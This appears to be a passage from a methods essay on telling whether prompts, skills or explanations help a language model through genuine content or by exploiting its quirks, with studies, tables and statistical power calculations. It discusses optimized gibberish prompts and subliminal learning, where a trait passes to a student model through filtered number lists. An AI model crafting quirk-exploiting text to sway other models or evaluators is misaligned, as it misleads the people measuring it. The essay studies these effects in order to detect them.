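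The mathematics results suggest that texts developed with the small model don't always exploit its quirks. With texts from the same source, the same second reader gained 34.5 points in mathematics, more than the first reader's gain of 20.6. The spreadsheet skills could still exploit a quirk, since the same process could produce generally useful advice for one kind of task and exploit a quirk in another.

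The first reader can be too weak to follow advice it helped to produce. On questions about long financial documents, the skills developed with Qwen-3.5-4B lowered that model's own score from 30.2% to 28.5% but raised Qwen-3.6-27B's from 42.1% to 52.9%. According to the researchers, when small models worked through long documents, they lost track of the detailed search instructions and went back to their usual way of reading.

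### Skills that leave steps unsaid

A text can also suit a strong reader by leaving out what that reader would do without being told. In *Skill Transfer*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied skills that worked for a strong agent but often hurt weaker ones. Their method rewrites the skill for the weaker agent.

The strong and weak agents first attempt the same practice tasks with the same skill. A model converts their records into lists of steps, labelled by role, such as preparation, main action or check. A separate agent compares the lists to find steps that the weak agent skipped, did badly or took in the wrong order, and another edits the skill. The weak agent tries again with the new version. After up to six rounds, the researchers keep the version that scores best on 30 separate validation tasks.

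They tested eight combinations of weak agent and task, using spreadsheets, financial documents and data analysis.

| Weak agent | Tasks | No skill | Original skill | Rewritten skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | Spreadsheets | 15.5% | 25.5% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Spreadsheets | 48.0% | 39.5% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Spreadsheets | 22.0% | 15.5% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Financial documents | 17.1% | 8.6% | 18.6% |
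| GPT-5.4-mini | Financial documents | 21.4% | 14.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Data analysis | 74.7% | 68.7% | 80.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Data analysis | 77.3% | 81.3% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Data analysis | 19.3% | 7.3% | 22.0% |

The weak agent scored lower with the original skill than with no skill in six of the eight settings. In all eight, it scored higher with the rewritten skill than with either the original or no skill. The gain over the original ranged from 4.7 to 23 points, while the gain over no skill exceeded 10 points only for GPT-4.1-mini on spreadsheets.

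The individual comparisons are noisy because the tests had only 70 to 200 tasks. If the tasks count as independent samples, only one of the six losses, the 12-point loss on Qwen3.5-2B, is clearly larger than chance would explain. The original skills' benefit to the strong agents was also fairly small, between 1.3 and 8.5 points. The consistent direction of the rewriting results is more convincing than any single comparison.

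Rewriting the skill also helped the strong agent, GPT-5.4. On spreadsheets, it scored 67.5% with the original skill, 76.5% with the version rewritten for GPT-4.1-mini and 81.3% with the version rewritten for GPT-5.4-mini. Lan and colleagues suggest that the strong agent had performed some unstated steps inconsistently, and that stating them made it more reliable.

That may be only part of the reason, because the rewriting changed and added instructions as well as stating hidden steps. The original spreadsheet skill required agents to always use formulas instead of calculating values in Python. The version for GPT-5.4-mini made this depend on the request and added new techniques, including a formula for averaging the latest few entries in a row. Some of the gain on both agents could come from this new content.

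The explanation that weak agents skip steps also looks incomplete. Lan and colleagues measured how much the weak agent's list of steps differed from the strong agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1. For GPT-5.4-mini on spreadsheets, the original skill reduced the difference from 0.227 to 0.111, but success fell from 48.0% to 39.5%. Part of that reduction is automatic, since loading the skill counts as a step, but the agent was still working more like the strong one while succeeding less often. Copying most of a demanding procedure may be worse than using a simpler one if the missing part is the check that catches mistakes.

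More detail doesn't help every weak reader either. Yu and colleagues wrote the same advice for household tasks at three levels of detail. The most detailed version raised Qwen3-14B's score from 37.9% to 47.5% but lowered Qwen3-8B's from 32.1% to 17.1%. In the records, Qwen3-8B often solved tasks with short, direct sequences of actions when it had no advice, and the advice led it to explore and deliberate too much. Lan and colleagues' edits may have worked better because they addressed omissions seen in the runs of the agent they were written for.

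### When a text makes the second reader worse

A text that nobody tuned to a reader can still cause a large loss, even though such a loss looks like stronger evidence of exploitation than a zero gain. Yang and colleagues tested an expert-written ALFWorld skill on seven models. It raised GPT-5.5's score by 8.2 points and lowered the scores of the other six. Three of those losses were small enough to be noise. The other three were 12.0 points for GPT-5.2, 14.9 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 16.4 for GPT-5.4-mini.

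Records of agents at work show how sound advice can do this. On spreadsheet tasks, Huang and colleagues found that skills often moved Qwen3.5-9B from rewriting whole tables to editing the workbook in place. This preserves the workbook's structure but is more complicated, and the model made more mistakes doing it. Skills more often led GPT-5.4 to switch from formulas to calculated values, which the benchmark's scoring handled more reliably.

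Worse performance by the second reader can even be a sign that the text has content. If Gemini's failed runs are full of the single-line commands that the skill recommends, Gemini interpreted the skill's instructions correctly and followed them. A string that worked only through another model's quirk might still distract Gemini, but it would contain no such instructions for Gemini to follow.

However, this shows only why the second reader got worse. A skill could contain poor advice for Gemini and also a phrase that exploits Qwen-3.5-4B. An investigator has to study the first reader to find out why it improved.

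### Telling a fitted text from an exploiting one

If a text is fitted to the first reader, we should be able to name the need it meets. That need should be visible in the reader's runs without the text, as the loop of picking up and putting back objects was. We should also be able to say which sentence addresses the need and why it would help.

If a text helps the first reader by correcting a specific mistake, other readers that make the same mistake should also improve, mainly on the tasks where they make it. Readers that don't make it should improve little. An investigator can check this by counting how often each reader makes the mistake without the text before looking at its gain, and by scoring the gain on separate runs to avoid regression to the mean.

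In Yang and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4's spreadsheet skill raised the score of GPT-5.4-nano, the second reader, by only 3.0 points, while a skill tuned on GPT-5.4-nano raised it by 19.0. The smaller model therefore had room to improve and could use a skill for these tasks. The main remaining explanations for the small gain are a poor fit, exploitation and noise. The next step is to check whether GPT-5.4-nano makes the mistakes that GPT-5.4's skill addresses.

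A fitted text should also still help after it is reworded, provided the new version keeps the same level of detail. Yu and colleagues' detailed versions, for instance, added worked examples and warnings about common mistakes, so a change in score between versions wouldn't show that the original wording exploited the reader.

One objection is that a reader's need may itself be a quirk. In the simulated shop, the three larger Qwen3 models wrote out reasoning before 57% to 97% of their actions and often ran out of steps. Without a skill, they succeeded 2.8% to 6.6% of the time, compared with 23.0% for the 4B model, which acted without writing out its reasoning first. Adapted skills raised the larger models' success rates to between 28.6% and 34.6%. Excessive deliberation is a quirk of these models, so one could say the skills exploited it.

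The best reply is that a text exploits a reader by relying on a quirk in how the reader responds to wording, whereas deliberating too long is a quirk in how the reader does the task. A supervisor would give the same advice to a person with that habit, and any clear phrasing of it should work. If "decide after one look" helped a model but "choose quickly, without a long discussion" didn't, the gain would depend on the particular phrase, and there would be good reason to suspect exploitation.

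This reply works only if the investigator identifies the need independently of the gain. Otherwise anyone could defend a gibberish prompt by claiming that the model "needed" to see those symbols. If the investigator defines the need only as doing better with this text, it can't explain the gain or help predict how other readers will do. In some texts, sound advice produces part of the gain and a lucky phrase produces the rest, so an estimate of each share is often the useful result.

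Drawing on several first readers can make a text less closely fitted to any one of them. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) reports 73.1% accuracy with skills drawn from several models' runs, against 36.0% to 59.4% with skills from a single model. But the same approach should also remove quirks that only one model has, so better transfer doesn't show whether the looser fit or the removal of quirks was responsible. In *SkillAdam* (2026), skills tuned on GPT-5.5 averaged 67.8% on GPT-5.4-mini, compared with 63.1% for skills from Yang and colleagues' method. The paper suggests that its skills capture procedures for the task instead of wording specific to GPT-5.5, but acknowledges that its experiment doesn't isolate the cause either.

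## What would show that a text exploits its reader

The phrase "decide after one look" might help an agent because it is good advice, or because the agent responds oddly to those words. An investigator can test which by rephrasing the advice, or by keeping the words but removing the advice. Both experiments need only the first reader, because exploitation is a claim about why that reader improved.

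### Two predictions

If a text exploits its first reader, paraphrasing it should shrink the reader's gain, and a placebo text that keeps the suspect wording but omits the useful content should still produce some gain. If the text doesn't exploit the reader, the paraphrase should work about as well as the original and the placebo should produce no gain.

Suppose the original gains G points, the rewrite R and the placebo P. If the content contributes C points and the wording W, and the two contributions simply add up, then

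G = C + W, R = C, P = W

so R and P should add up to G. The table applies this to a text that raises the first reader's score from 40% to 60%, which makes G 20 points.

| Gain with the rewrite | Gain with the placebo | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | The content produces the gain |
| 0 | 20 | The wording produces the gain without the content, so the text exploits the reader |
| 12 | 8 | The content produces about 12 points and the wording about 8 |
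| 0 | 0 | The rewrite lost something important, or the content helps only in its original wording |
| 20 | 20 | The placebo still contains something useful, or almost any text helps |
| 30 | 0 | The rewrite added content or made it clearer |

If both versions raise the reader's score by 20 points, the investigator can try an ordinary text of the same length on an unrelated subject. If that text also raises the score by 20 points, the reader seems to benefit from having any text at all before the questions.

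The result is hardest to interpret when both scores are zero. A reader may understand a piece of advice in only one phrasing. The text then tells the reader something useful, but the gain still depends on a quirk. Reporting both scores is better than forcing such a text into one category.

Small tests can't detect a mixed result. With 200 answers per condition, a placebo gain of 8 points has a standard error of about 5 points, so it could easily be chance. With 800 answers, the standard error falls to about 2.5.

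All the scores should come from new tasks, because selection inflates the original's score but not the rewrite's. If the original gained 20 points on the tasks used to select it and its true gain is 15, a rewrite that helps just as much will appear to lose 5 points.

New tasks can also expose a gain that has little to do with content. In *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?*, Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues (2023) tuned five-token prompts for completing facts, such as where a person was born. Always giving the most common answer for each kind of fact would have been right 26.9% of the time, while human-written prompts averaged only 22.0% across 15 models. A tuned prompt could therefore improve accuracy just by steering a model towards common answers. That gain would shrink on new questions whose answers are more evenly spread.

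### Rewriting the text and auditing the result

To prepare a rewrite, the investigator first lists every claim and instruction in the original. Someone who hasn't seen the reader's results then writes several new versions from the list, keeping the layout the same because layout alone can change a score. Another person checks each version for anything missing or added.

The audit matters because a rewrite can look faithful and still lose most of the benefit. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had three language models answer questions about Wikipedia passages. A judge, GPT-5-mini, then predicted how each model would answer another question about the same passage. It did this for 1,204 pairs of questions, once with an explanation of the model's first answer and once without.

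One kind of explanation quoted the sentence in the passage that had most influenced the model's answer. For Llama-3-8B, the quotation raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 16.9 percentage points. When GPT-4o-mini, instructed not to add facts, turned the selected evidence into a fluent sentence, the gain was only 1.7 points.

A published example shows that this rewrite lost information as well as the quoted wording. The quoted sentence says that the engineer Arthur Woolf in 1804 invented a way to reduce heating and cooling, and in 1805 patented an engine. The rewrite mentions only the patent, so it would not help a judge predict an answer about the 1804 invention. The rewrite's score alone therefore doesn't establish that the quotations exploited the judge.

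Scores can also fall when no content is missing. In the same experiment, adding a sentence that named the most important word in the quotation cut the gain from 16.9 points to 8.9, although the whole quotation was still there. Nobody had selected these explanations for the judge's score, so the score of an honest text can evidently be this sensitive to a small change.

The performance of human-written prompts also varies a lot. Deng and colleagues tried three prompts with similar meanings for rewriting a sentence to have the opposite sentiment. The prompts averaged 53.4, with a standard deviation of 7.9, on a 0 to 100 scale that combines style accuracy, content preservation and fluency. An investigator should therefore also rewrite some texts that nobody suspects of exploiting the reader. If the gains from those texts fall by 8 points on average after rewriting, a similar fall for the suspect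 text is weak evidence of exploitation.

The audit should also catch the opposite error, where the editor adds knowledge the original lacked and so hides a gain that came from the original's wording.

A person could also write a new text from the same list of facts without seeing the original. If the original produces a 20-point gain and the new text produces 19, unusual wording can explain little of the gain. If the new text produces only 8, exploitation could explain the 12-point difference, but so could better examples or a clearer order in the original. The new text should go through the same audit as the rewrite.

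### Placebo, shuffled and trimmed texts

Suppose every line of the library note begins with "desk rule final", and the investigator suspects that this phrase causes reader A's gain. A placebo would keep the phrase and the sentence patterns but replace the facts about loans, cards and closing days with facts about the car park. Irrelevant facts are better than false ones because a false closing day would give A wrong answers, which could hide a gain from the phrase.

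The main risk is that the placebo still has useful content. Hong and Roth's experiment includes a placebo explanation that keeps the usual opening but quotes a random sentence from the passage. These explanations raised the judge's accuracy on Llama-3-8B by 4.5 points, compared with 16.9 points when the explanation quoted the most influential sentence, so roughly 12 points of the gain depended on choosing the right sentence.

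The remaining 4.5 points may not come from the wording. The formal description of the experiment includes the passage in the judge's input, but the published prompt templates leave it out. If the judge didn't see the passage, even a random sentence from it would sometimes contain the answer to the next question.

Unreadable prompts are harder to test, because nobody knows which parts are content and which are wording. Random strings are a partial control. In Deng and colleagues' sentiment task, the largest GPT-2 model scored 33.6 with no prompt, 34.7 with five random tokens and 61.4 with a tuned prompt. So the tuned prompt didn't help only because it was strange, but we can't tell from these scores whether its tokens hinted at the task or triggered a quirk in the model.

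Shuffling a text's words keeps its vocabulary but often removes only part of its content. In Duan and colleagues' tests, models still answered just over half of the factual questions from shuffled passages. On simple mathematics problems, shuffling cut the same models' accuracy from 88% to 27%. A name and a number may be enough to answer a factual question, but a mathematics problem depends on how the words relate to each other.

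A large fall in accuracy after shuffling a text doesn't show that the text exploits its reader, because ordinary sentences also depend on word order. When Rakotonirina and colleagues shuffled the prompts they had tuned on the model BERT-base, accuracy fell from 50.1% to 11.5%. To interpret such a fall, the investigator needs to shuffle a human-written text for comparison. Low starting accuracy can also make prompts look robust to shuffling. Prompts tuned on a medium-sized GPT-2 kept 32% of their accuracy after shuffling, compared with 23% for BERT-base, but they started at only 18.6%. The researchers warn that this apparent robustness may be a floor effect.

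Trimming is more informative when the investigator removes one claim at a time and predicts which questions the reader will then answer less well. If the investigator cuts the sentence about Wednesdays from the library note, reader A should do worse on questions about closing days but not on questions about loans. Removing a phrase that exploits A is more likely to lower A's scores on many kinds of question.

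An even simpler test is to change the fact. If the investigator replaces "Wednesdays" with "Thursdays" and A begins to answer "Thursday", A is using the sentence's content. The wording might also help A, so the placebo is still useful.

Deleting individual words is riskier because a damaged text can work better than the original. In *Evolving Prompts In-Context*, Wang, Hu and Bing (2025) shortened an instruction to solve problems step by step to "Let's work out step by step sure we right answer". InstructGPT's accuracy on a set of arithmetic problems rose from 81.5% to 86.7%. The shortened prompt's odd grammar doesn't prove that it exploits the model, because it still contains the main advice.

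Wang and colleagues also found that deleting a prompt's words in different orders led to final prompts with quite different scores. Experimenters should therefore choose the deletions in advance, or test the interesting ones again on new tasks.

### A third reader that starts at the same score

An extra reader is much more useful if the investigator chooses one that rules out innocent explanations for failure. The best choice is a model from a different family that scores the same as the first reader without a text. It should miss most of the same facts on a pretest and improve after reading a human-written text on the subject. It should also make the mistakes that the suspect text addresses, because otherwise the text may simply not fit it.

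If such a reader receives the text in a usable form and still gains nothing, the main remaining explanations are exploitation and chance. For example, if 10% of texts exploit their first reader, 80% of those fail to help a second reader, and 30% of honest texts also fail, then a failed text has a 23% chance of being exploitative. If only 10% of honest texts failed, that chance would rise to 47%.

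Gemma-4-31B was close to this ideal in *WikiSkill*'s mathematics tests. Its starting score was within 5 points of Qwen-3.5-4B's, and it gained more than Qwen did from skills developed with Qwen, so a quirk of Qwen is unlikely to explain the gains.

The second reader should come from a different model family than the first because related models may respond to odd wording in similar ways. Rakotonirina and colleagues' results suggest how strong this effect can be. The table compares their results for human-written prompts and prompts tuned on BERT-base.

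| Reader | Human-written prompts | Prompts tuned on BERT-base | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base (first reader) | 34.8% | 50.1% | 15.3 |
| BERT-large | 35.8% | 47.0% | 11.2 |
| DistilBERT | 6.8% | 15.8% | 9.0 |
| Average of 12 models from other families | 21.1% | 24.2% | 3.1 |

The tuned prompts kept much of their advantage within the BERT family but lost most of it outside it. An investigator who used only BERT-large as a second reader would have missed how much the prompts depended on the family.

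Shared quirks are one explanation for this pattern, and the format may be another. Some of the tuned prompts contain invented words such as "publishedtoon", which models from different families may split into different tokens. The researchers suggest that this could make the prompts fragile. Repeating the comparison with real words in place of the invented ones would help show how much this matters.

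### What unintelligible prompts contain

Deng and colleagues' gibberish prompts from 2022 are an early example of reader-specific effects. In a sentiment test, a two-token prompt tuned on the large version of GPT-2 reached 88.1% accuracy on that model but only 65.5% on the smallest GPT-2, where guessing would give 50%.

The same GPT-2 prompts reached 87.8% on RoBERTa-large, a model from another family, which was better than a human-written prompt. Anyone who tested only that model would have concluded that the effect transferred. Even so, the success gives little reason to think the prompts were useful instructions, because two unreadable tokens can hardly explain how to judge sentiment.

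Later work suggests that such strings often mix meaningful and meaningless parts. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, studied 208 machine-generated ten-token prompts. Each made the model Pythia-6.9B produce the same continuation as an ordinary passage of text did.

The researchers could delete at least one token from 73% of the prompts without changing the continuation. They then tried replacing each remaining token with each of 10,000 common ones. About 76% of the tokens had at least one substitute that left the continuation the same. Some had hundreds of unrelated substitutes, while others had only a few, often with a similar meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland".

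The tokens with few substitutes seem to work as keywords. Those with many are harder to explain, because some token has to fill that position but its meaning hardly matters. The last token was almost impossible to replace and often led naturally into the continuation. Some of these patterns also appeared in ordinary text, so they reflect how these models process language in general.

This study measured whether a prompt reproduced a particular continuation, so it doesn't show how much of a gain on a task would come from keywords and how much from fillers. But it suggests testing an unreadable prompt by replacing its apparent keywords with near synonyms. If the gain survives, the reader is probably responding to the keywords' meaning.

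Looking inside the model can't yet settle whether a text exploits its reader. Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, found that machine-generated and human prompts trigger different internal patterns even when the outputs are similar. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, could distinguish the two kinds of prompt from small subsets of a model's internal activity. They also found that the optimized prompts consisted mainly of punctuation and relatively rare nouns.

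These measurements could help detect strange wording, but strange wording can still convey content. An unusual internal pattern is therefore a reason to run the rewrite and placebo tests but can't replace them.

### Training on a text is different from reading it

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that one model could pass a trait to another through apparently unrelated data, mainly when the two shared a base model. Some people take this effect, called subliminal learning, as evidence that texts can carry hidden signals for particular models.

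Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, investigated how this happens. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They removed any output that contained something other than numbers and separators, trained a student model on 10,000 of the remaining outputs, and asked the student about its favourite animal.

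When wolves were the chosen animal, the student mentioned them in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training only on numbers, it mentioned them in 50.4% of its answers in one setup. This resembles the placebo prediction for exploitation, because the effect remained without any readable content about wolves.

However, the student's weights changed during training, while a reader in the second-reader test has fixed weights and only has the text in its input. Subliminal learning therefore doesn't show that a model would respond the same way to reading those numbers in a prompt.

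The effect was also fragile. The 50.4% came from a student that was trained and tested with the same system prompt. When tested with an empty system prompt, the same student mentioned wolves only 12.9% of the time. The researchers trained it with LoRA, a method that adds a small set of trainable weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. When they trained all the weights instead, the effect disappeared.

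Hong and Roth show the difference between training and reading more directly. Reading quoted sentences improved their judge's predictions by 9.9 to 16.9 points. They also trained a small model to imitate each of the three models, with or without the quotations as extra training material, and the quotations changed the small model's accuracy by at most 1 point. A text can evidently be useful to read and almost useless to train on, so an investigator should test it in the way people intend to use it.

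### Reasoning passed between models

A text can contain both useful content and information about a particular model. Hong and Roth also tested explanations in which a model reasoned step by step before answering. Llama's reasoning improved the judge's predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points and its predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points.

The difference of 5.8 points overstates how specific the reasoning was to Llama, because the comparison changes which model the judge has to predict. In the table, the predicted model stays the same and only the source of the reasoning changes.

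| Predicted model | Gain from its own reasoning | Average gain from the other two models' reasoning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 24.0 | 20.9 | 3.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 18.4 | 16.9 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.3 | 21.0 | 1.3 |

On average, another model's reasoning preserved about 91% of the gain. A model's own reasoning worked best in all six comparisons, which suggests that a small part of the gain is specific to the model. But each gain has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

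The reader in this experiment is the judge, which stays the same throughout, so the model-specific component isn't evidence that the reasoning exploited the judge. It could be accurate information, such as a sign that Llama tends to decline questions the passage doesn't answer.

In a smaller check, Hong and Roth changed the reader, using DeepSeek-R1 to judge Llama's explanations. The gain from step-by-step reasoning fell from 24.0 points to 17.9, and the gain from quoting the most influential sentence fell from 16.9 to 3.9. The quoted text was little more than a sentence from Wikipedia, and nobody had tuned it for the original judge, though an investigator might call its result a failed transfer.

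In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) took one model's reasoning and had another language model remove any explicit statements of the answer. They then placed the edited reasoning where a receiving model would normally write its own, and had that model give an answer. For the control, they left the reasoning section empty.

The five models answered 100 questions that required a medical calculation from a patient's notes. With no reasoning, pairs of models gave the same answer 25% of the time. Shared reasoning raised this to as much as 66%. On a second test, in which models had to infer an instruction from examples, agreement rose from 54% to 62%.

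Two models can agree on a wrong answer, so agreement isn't the same as success. The medical results show how much the effects on accuracy could differ.

| Reader | No reasoning | Reasoning from the 1.5B Nemotron model | Reasoning from GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 1.5B | 10% | 14% | 26% |
| OpenThinker-7B | 18% | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 45% | 24% | 43% |
| QwQ-32B | 36% | 30% | 40% |
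| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 38% | 34% | 44% |

Nemotron's own reasoning raised its score by 4 points but lowered GPT-OSS-20B's by 21. This is weak evidence that the reasoning exploits Nemotron, because nobody selected it to raise Nemotron's score, and a 4-point gain on 100 questions is well within the noise. The 21-point loss is too large to blame on chance, but the simpler explanation is that a weak model wrote poor reasoning and a stronger one followed it.

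Training can also increase agreement without improving the content. Pal and colleagues trained a small DeepSeek model with reinforcement learning on medical calculations. After the training, agreement among the five readers of its reasoning rose from 11% to 39%, but their average accuracy barely changed, going from 30% to 29%. When the researchers trained a small Llama model the same way, both measures improved.

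Several readers can respond to a text in the same way without learning anything true from it. Some exploits also work on several readers, so a text's success with a second reader doesn't prove that it isn't an exploit. An investigator should score readers' answers for correctness instead of agreement, and run the rewrite and placebo tests on texts that work on a second reader as well as on those that don't.

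## The checks in order, applied to a published case

Rewrites and placebos test the first reader directly, but someone has to write them, audit them and run them on new tasks. Simpler checks can explain many failed transfers, so it makes sense to start with those that mostly reuse existing scores and logs and leave those that need new texts or new models until last.

### Seven checks, cheapest first

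1. Run both readers on fresh tasks, with and without the text. If the first reader's gain disappears, it was probably luck in the selection, and there is nothing left to explain. If the second reader's gain could still plausibly be large, the test was too small and needs more tasks. Go on only if the first reader's gain holds up and the second reader's is demonstrably small.
2. Check the logs to confirm that the second reader received the whole text. If it didn't, fix the delivery and repeat the test. A gain ends the inquiry, and a second failure sends it on.
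3. Compare the second reader's baseline with its ceiling. If the headroom is smaller than the gain the investigator was looking for, the failure is uninformative, and the inquiry stops until someone finds harder tasks or a weaker reader. With ample headroom, continue.
4. Use separate no-text runs to find the tasks that the second reader can't already do. If the text helps with those about as much as it helps the first reader with its own unknown tasks, prior knowledge explains the failure. If it doesn't help there either, continue.
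5. Give the second reader the same words in a layout it handles well. A gain on new tasks ends the inquiry.
6. Give the first reader a content-preserving rewrite and a placebo text. The inquiry ends if only the rewrite keeps the gain (the second reader's failure is then probably a matter of fit), if only the placebo does (exploitation), or if each produces part of it. If neither version produces a gain, continue.
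7. Find a third reader from another model family that has the same baseline as the first and makes the same mistakes. If it gains, a quirk peculiar to the first reader is an unlikely explanation. If it doesn't, exploitation becomes more likely but remains unproved.

The first five checks can explain the failure without ruling out exploitation. For example, a text may repeat what the second reader already knows and also exploit the first reader. Anyone with a separate reason for suspicion, such as a gibberish prompt, should go straight to the sixth check.

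### Four conditions on the same items

One experiment can supply most of the data for these checks. Both readers attempt the same items under four conditions (no text, the original, the rewrite and the placebo), with a new session for each. People can't attempt the same item four times, so each person should see each item once, with the conditions rotated from person to person.

Using the same items in every condition makes the comparison more precise, because an item that is hard in one condition is usually hard in the others. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5, and pairing them by question reduces the variance of the difference by a third.

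A mixed-effects logistic regression can analyse all eight sets at once:

log-odds of a right answer = baseline + condition + reader + (condition × reader) + item

The baseline is reader A's log-odds of success on an average item without a text. The condition terms are A's gains in log-odds from the original, the rewrite and the placebo, and the reader term is B's log-odds minus A's without a text. Each condition × reader term is B's gain from that version minus A's. In the earlier example, where A goes from 40% to 60% and B from 80% to 86%, the original's condition term is about 0.81 and its interaction term about −0.38, ignoring differences between items.

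The item term is a random effect, so the model treats the items as a sample from a larger pool and estimates how much their difficulty varies. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) uses a simple version of this model, with one term for the prompt's format and a random effect for the item, to compare four ways of writing numbers in multiplication problems. It tests whether format matters at all before comparing pairs of formats, which is sensible when there are many possible comparisons.

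A text may also help more with some items than with others. The investigator can allow for this by adding a "random slope", which lets the effect of the condition vary by item. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends adding random slopes where the design calls for them, unless the statistical model then fails to converge.

The readers should usually be fixed effects, because the investigator chose them deliberately to learn about those particular models. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) takes this approach, while treating both items and prompt variants as random. Treating rewrites as random is useful here too. With five rewrites instead of one, the investigator can estimate how much the gain varies between faithful rewrites, and so avoid attributing the effect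 of one clumsy paraphrase to the original's wording. *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (2024) treats the models as random as well, which suits a question about language models in general.

The interaction term can have one sign in log-odds and the opposite sign in percentage points, according to a post on the research-methods blog Data Colada. Suppose a text raises A from 40% to 60% and B from 90% to 97%. A gains more in percentage points (20 versus 7), but B gains more in log-odds (1.28 versus 0.81). The investigator should convert the model's predictions back into percentages and report the results on both scales.

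### Why comparing two gains takes more items

A gain is the difference between two noisy scores, so a difference between two gains involves four. If all four scores are equally noisy, the standard error of that difference is about 1.4 times that of a single gain. Even if the second reader gains nothing, showing that the gains differ therefore takes twice as many items per condition as detecting the first reader's gain. Data Colada derives this rule for psychology experiments and adds that the number rises to four times if the effect shrinks by 70% instead of disappearing. With the original number of items, the power, or chance of detecting a real difference, would fall from 80% to 51% even if the second gain is zero.

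The problem is worse when both readers gain something. In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, Gelman (2023) compares the difference between two groups' gains with their average gain. If the gains are 25 and 15 points, the difference is half the average and its standard error is twice as large, so detecting it with the same power takes 16 times the sample. The factor is 4 for gains of 30 and 10, and 1 for gains of 40 and 0. In the first case, an experiment with 80% power to detect the average gain has only 10% power to detect the difference, and the few differences that do reach significance will be, on average, more than three times too large.

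Here is the calculation for one failed transfer. Score each item +1 if the text turns a wrong answer into a right one, −1 if it does the opposite, and 0 if nothing changes. If a share c of the items changes and the gain is g, the variance of these scores is c − g². The number of items needed to detect the gain with 80% power, at the usual 5% significance level, is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (c − g²) / g²

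If the text corrects 25% of A's answers and spoils 5%, then c is 0.30, g is 0.20, and n = 7.85 × 0.26 / 0.04, which rounds up to 52 items. If the text also corrects 15% of B's answers and spoils 15%, B's true gain is zero, and the variance of the difference between the readers is 0.26 + 0.30 = 0.56, assuming their changes are independent. The same formula then gives 110 items.

| What the investigator wants to establish | Items needed |
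|---|---|
| A gains from the text (true gain 20 points) | 52 |
| A gains more than B (B's true gain is 0) | 110 |
| A gains more than B (B's true gain is 6 points) | 223 |
| B gains less than 5 points (B's true gain is 0) | 742 |
| B's gain is between −5 and +5 points (B's true gain is 0) | 1,028 |

A test with 60 items could easily detect A's gain and still be far too small to support any claim about B.

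Asking each question several times helps up to a point. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, the smallest difference the test can reliably detect falls from 13.2 points with one answer per question to 7.5 with ten. Further repeats help little, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of questions. Related questions add less information than the same number of independent ones. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error was three times as large once Miller allowed for the grouping. For evaluations with several levels of grouping, *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) offers a Bayesian form of the hierarchical model.

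### Showing that a gain is too small to matter

The last two rows of the table use equivalence tests. An ordinary test assumes that B's gain is zero, and a small or noisy experiment tends not to reject that assumption. An equivalence test instead assumes that the gain is at least as large as some margin, which the data must rule out. The standard version, TOST (two one-sided tests), requires the whole 90% confidence interval to lie inside the margin.

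The investigator has to choose the margin before seeing the results. For a text that gives the first reader 20 points, 5 points might be a reasonable limit for "no meaningful gain". *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited 16 published claims that a compressed language model performs as well as the original, and found none with a numerical margin stated in advance.

Singh also gives a planning formula for paired items, in which sd is the standard deviation of the item scores and m is the margin:

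n = [(1.64 + 0.84) × sd / m]²

The paper says this formula gives 80% power when the true difference is zero. For a two-sided test the power is 60%, because chance can push the estimate past either limit. Reaching 80% requires replacing 0.84 with 1.28, which adds 39% to the number of items. But showing that transfer failed requires only the upper limit, since a loss also counts as a failure, and 0.84 is correct for that one-sided test. With an sd of √0.30 and a margin of 0.05, the formula gives the 742 items in the table.

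The number of items needed rises quickly if B has a small true gain. If that gain is 2 points, the test must distinguish 2 from 5 instead of 0 from 5, which takes about 2,060 items.

An effect can be statistically significant and still fall within the equivalence margin. *NOLLI* (2026) compared 12 models on Korean and English versions of the same kinds of puzzle, with a margin of 10 points. For four models, a paired test found a significant difference between the languages, but none of these differences exceeded 4.8 points, and all 12 models passed the equivalence test. Similarly, a second reader could gain a statistically significant 2 points from a text that gave the first reader 20.

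The gain can also be near zero when many answers have changed. Singh compared two compressed versions of one model on 1,000 mathematics problems. Their scores differed by only 0.58 points, but they disagreed on 17.7% of the problems, with 9.1% solved only by one version and 8.5% only by the other. If a text leaves B's score unchanged but changes many more of its answers than a second run without the text does, B received the text and responded to it. The investigator can then look at which answers the text corrected and which it made wrong.

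### RLPE

*RLPE* (Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar, 2026) trained a model to write prompts and reported how well they worked for six readers. The writer is Qwen-3.5-9B, which has 9 billion parameters. The first reader is gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, set to low reasoning effort.

The writer receives records of ten attempts by the reader. Each record contains the question, the reader's reasoning and reply, whether the reply was right, and the correct answer. The writer then produces one prompt, made up of a system prompt and a template that goes around every question. During training, gpt-oss-20b attempts the same ten questions again with the new prompt, and its accuracy is the writer's reward. Each training run generated 12,800 prompts.

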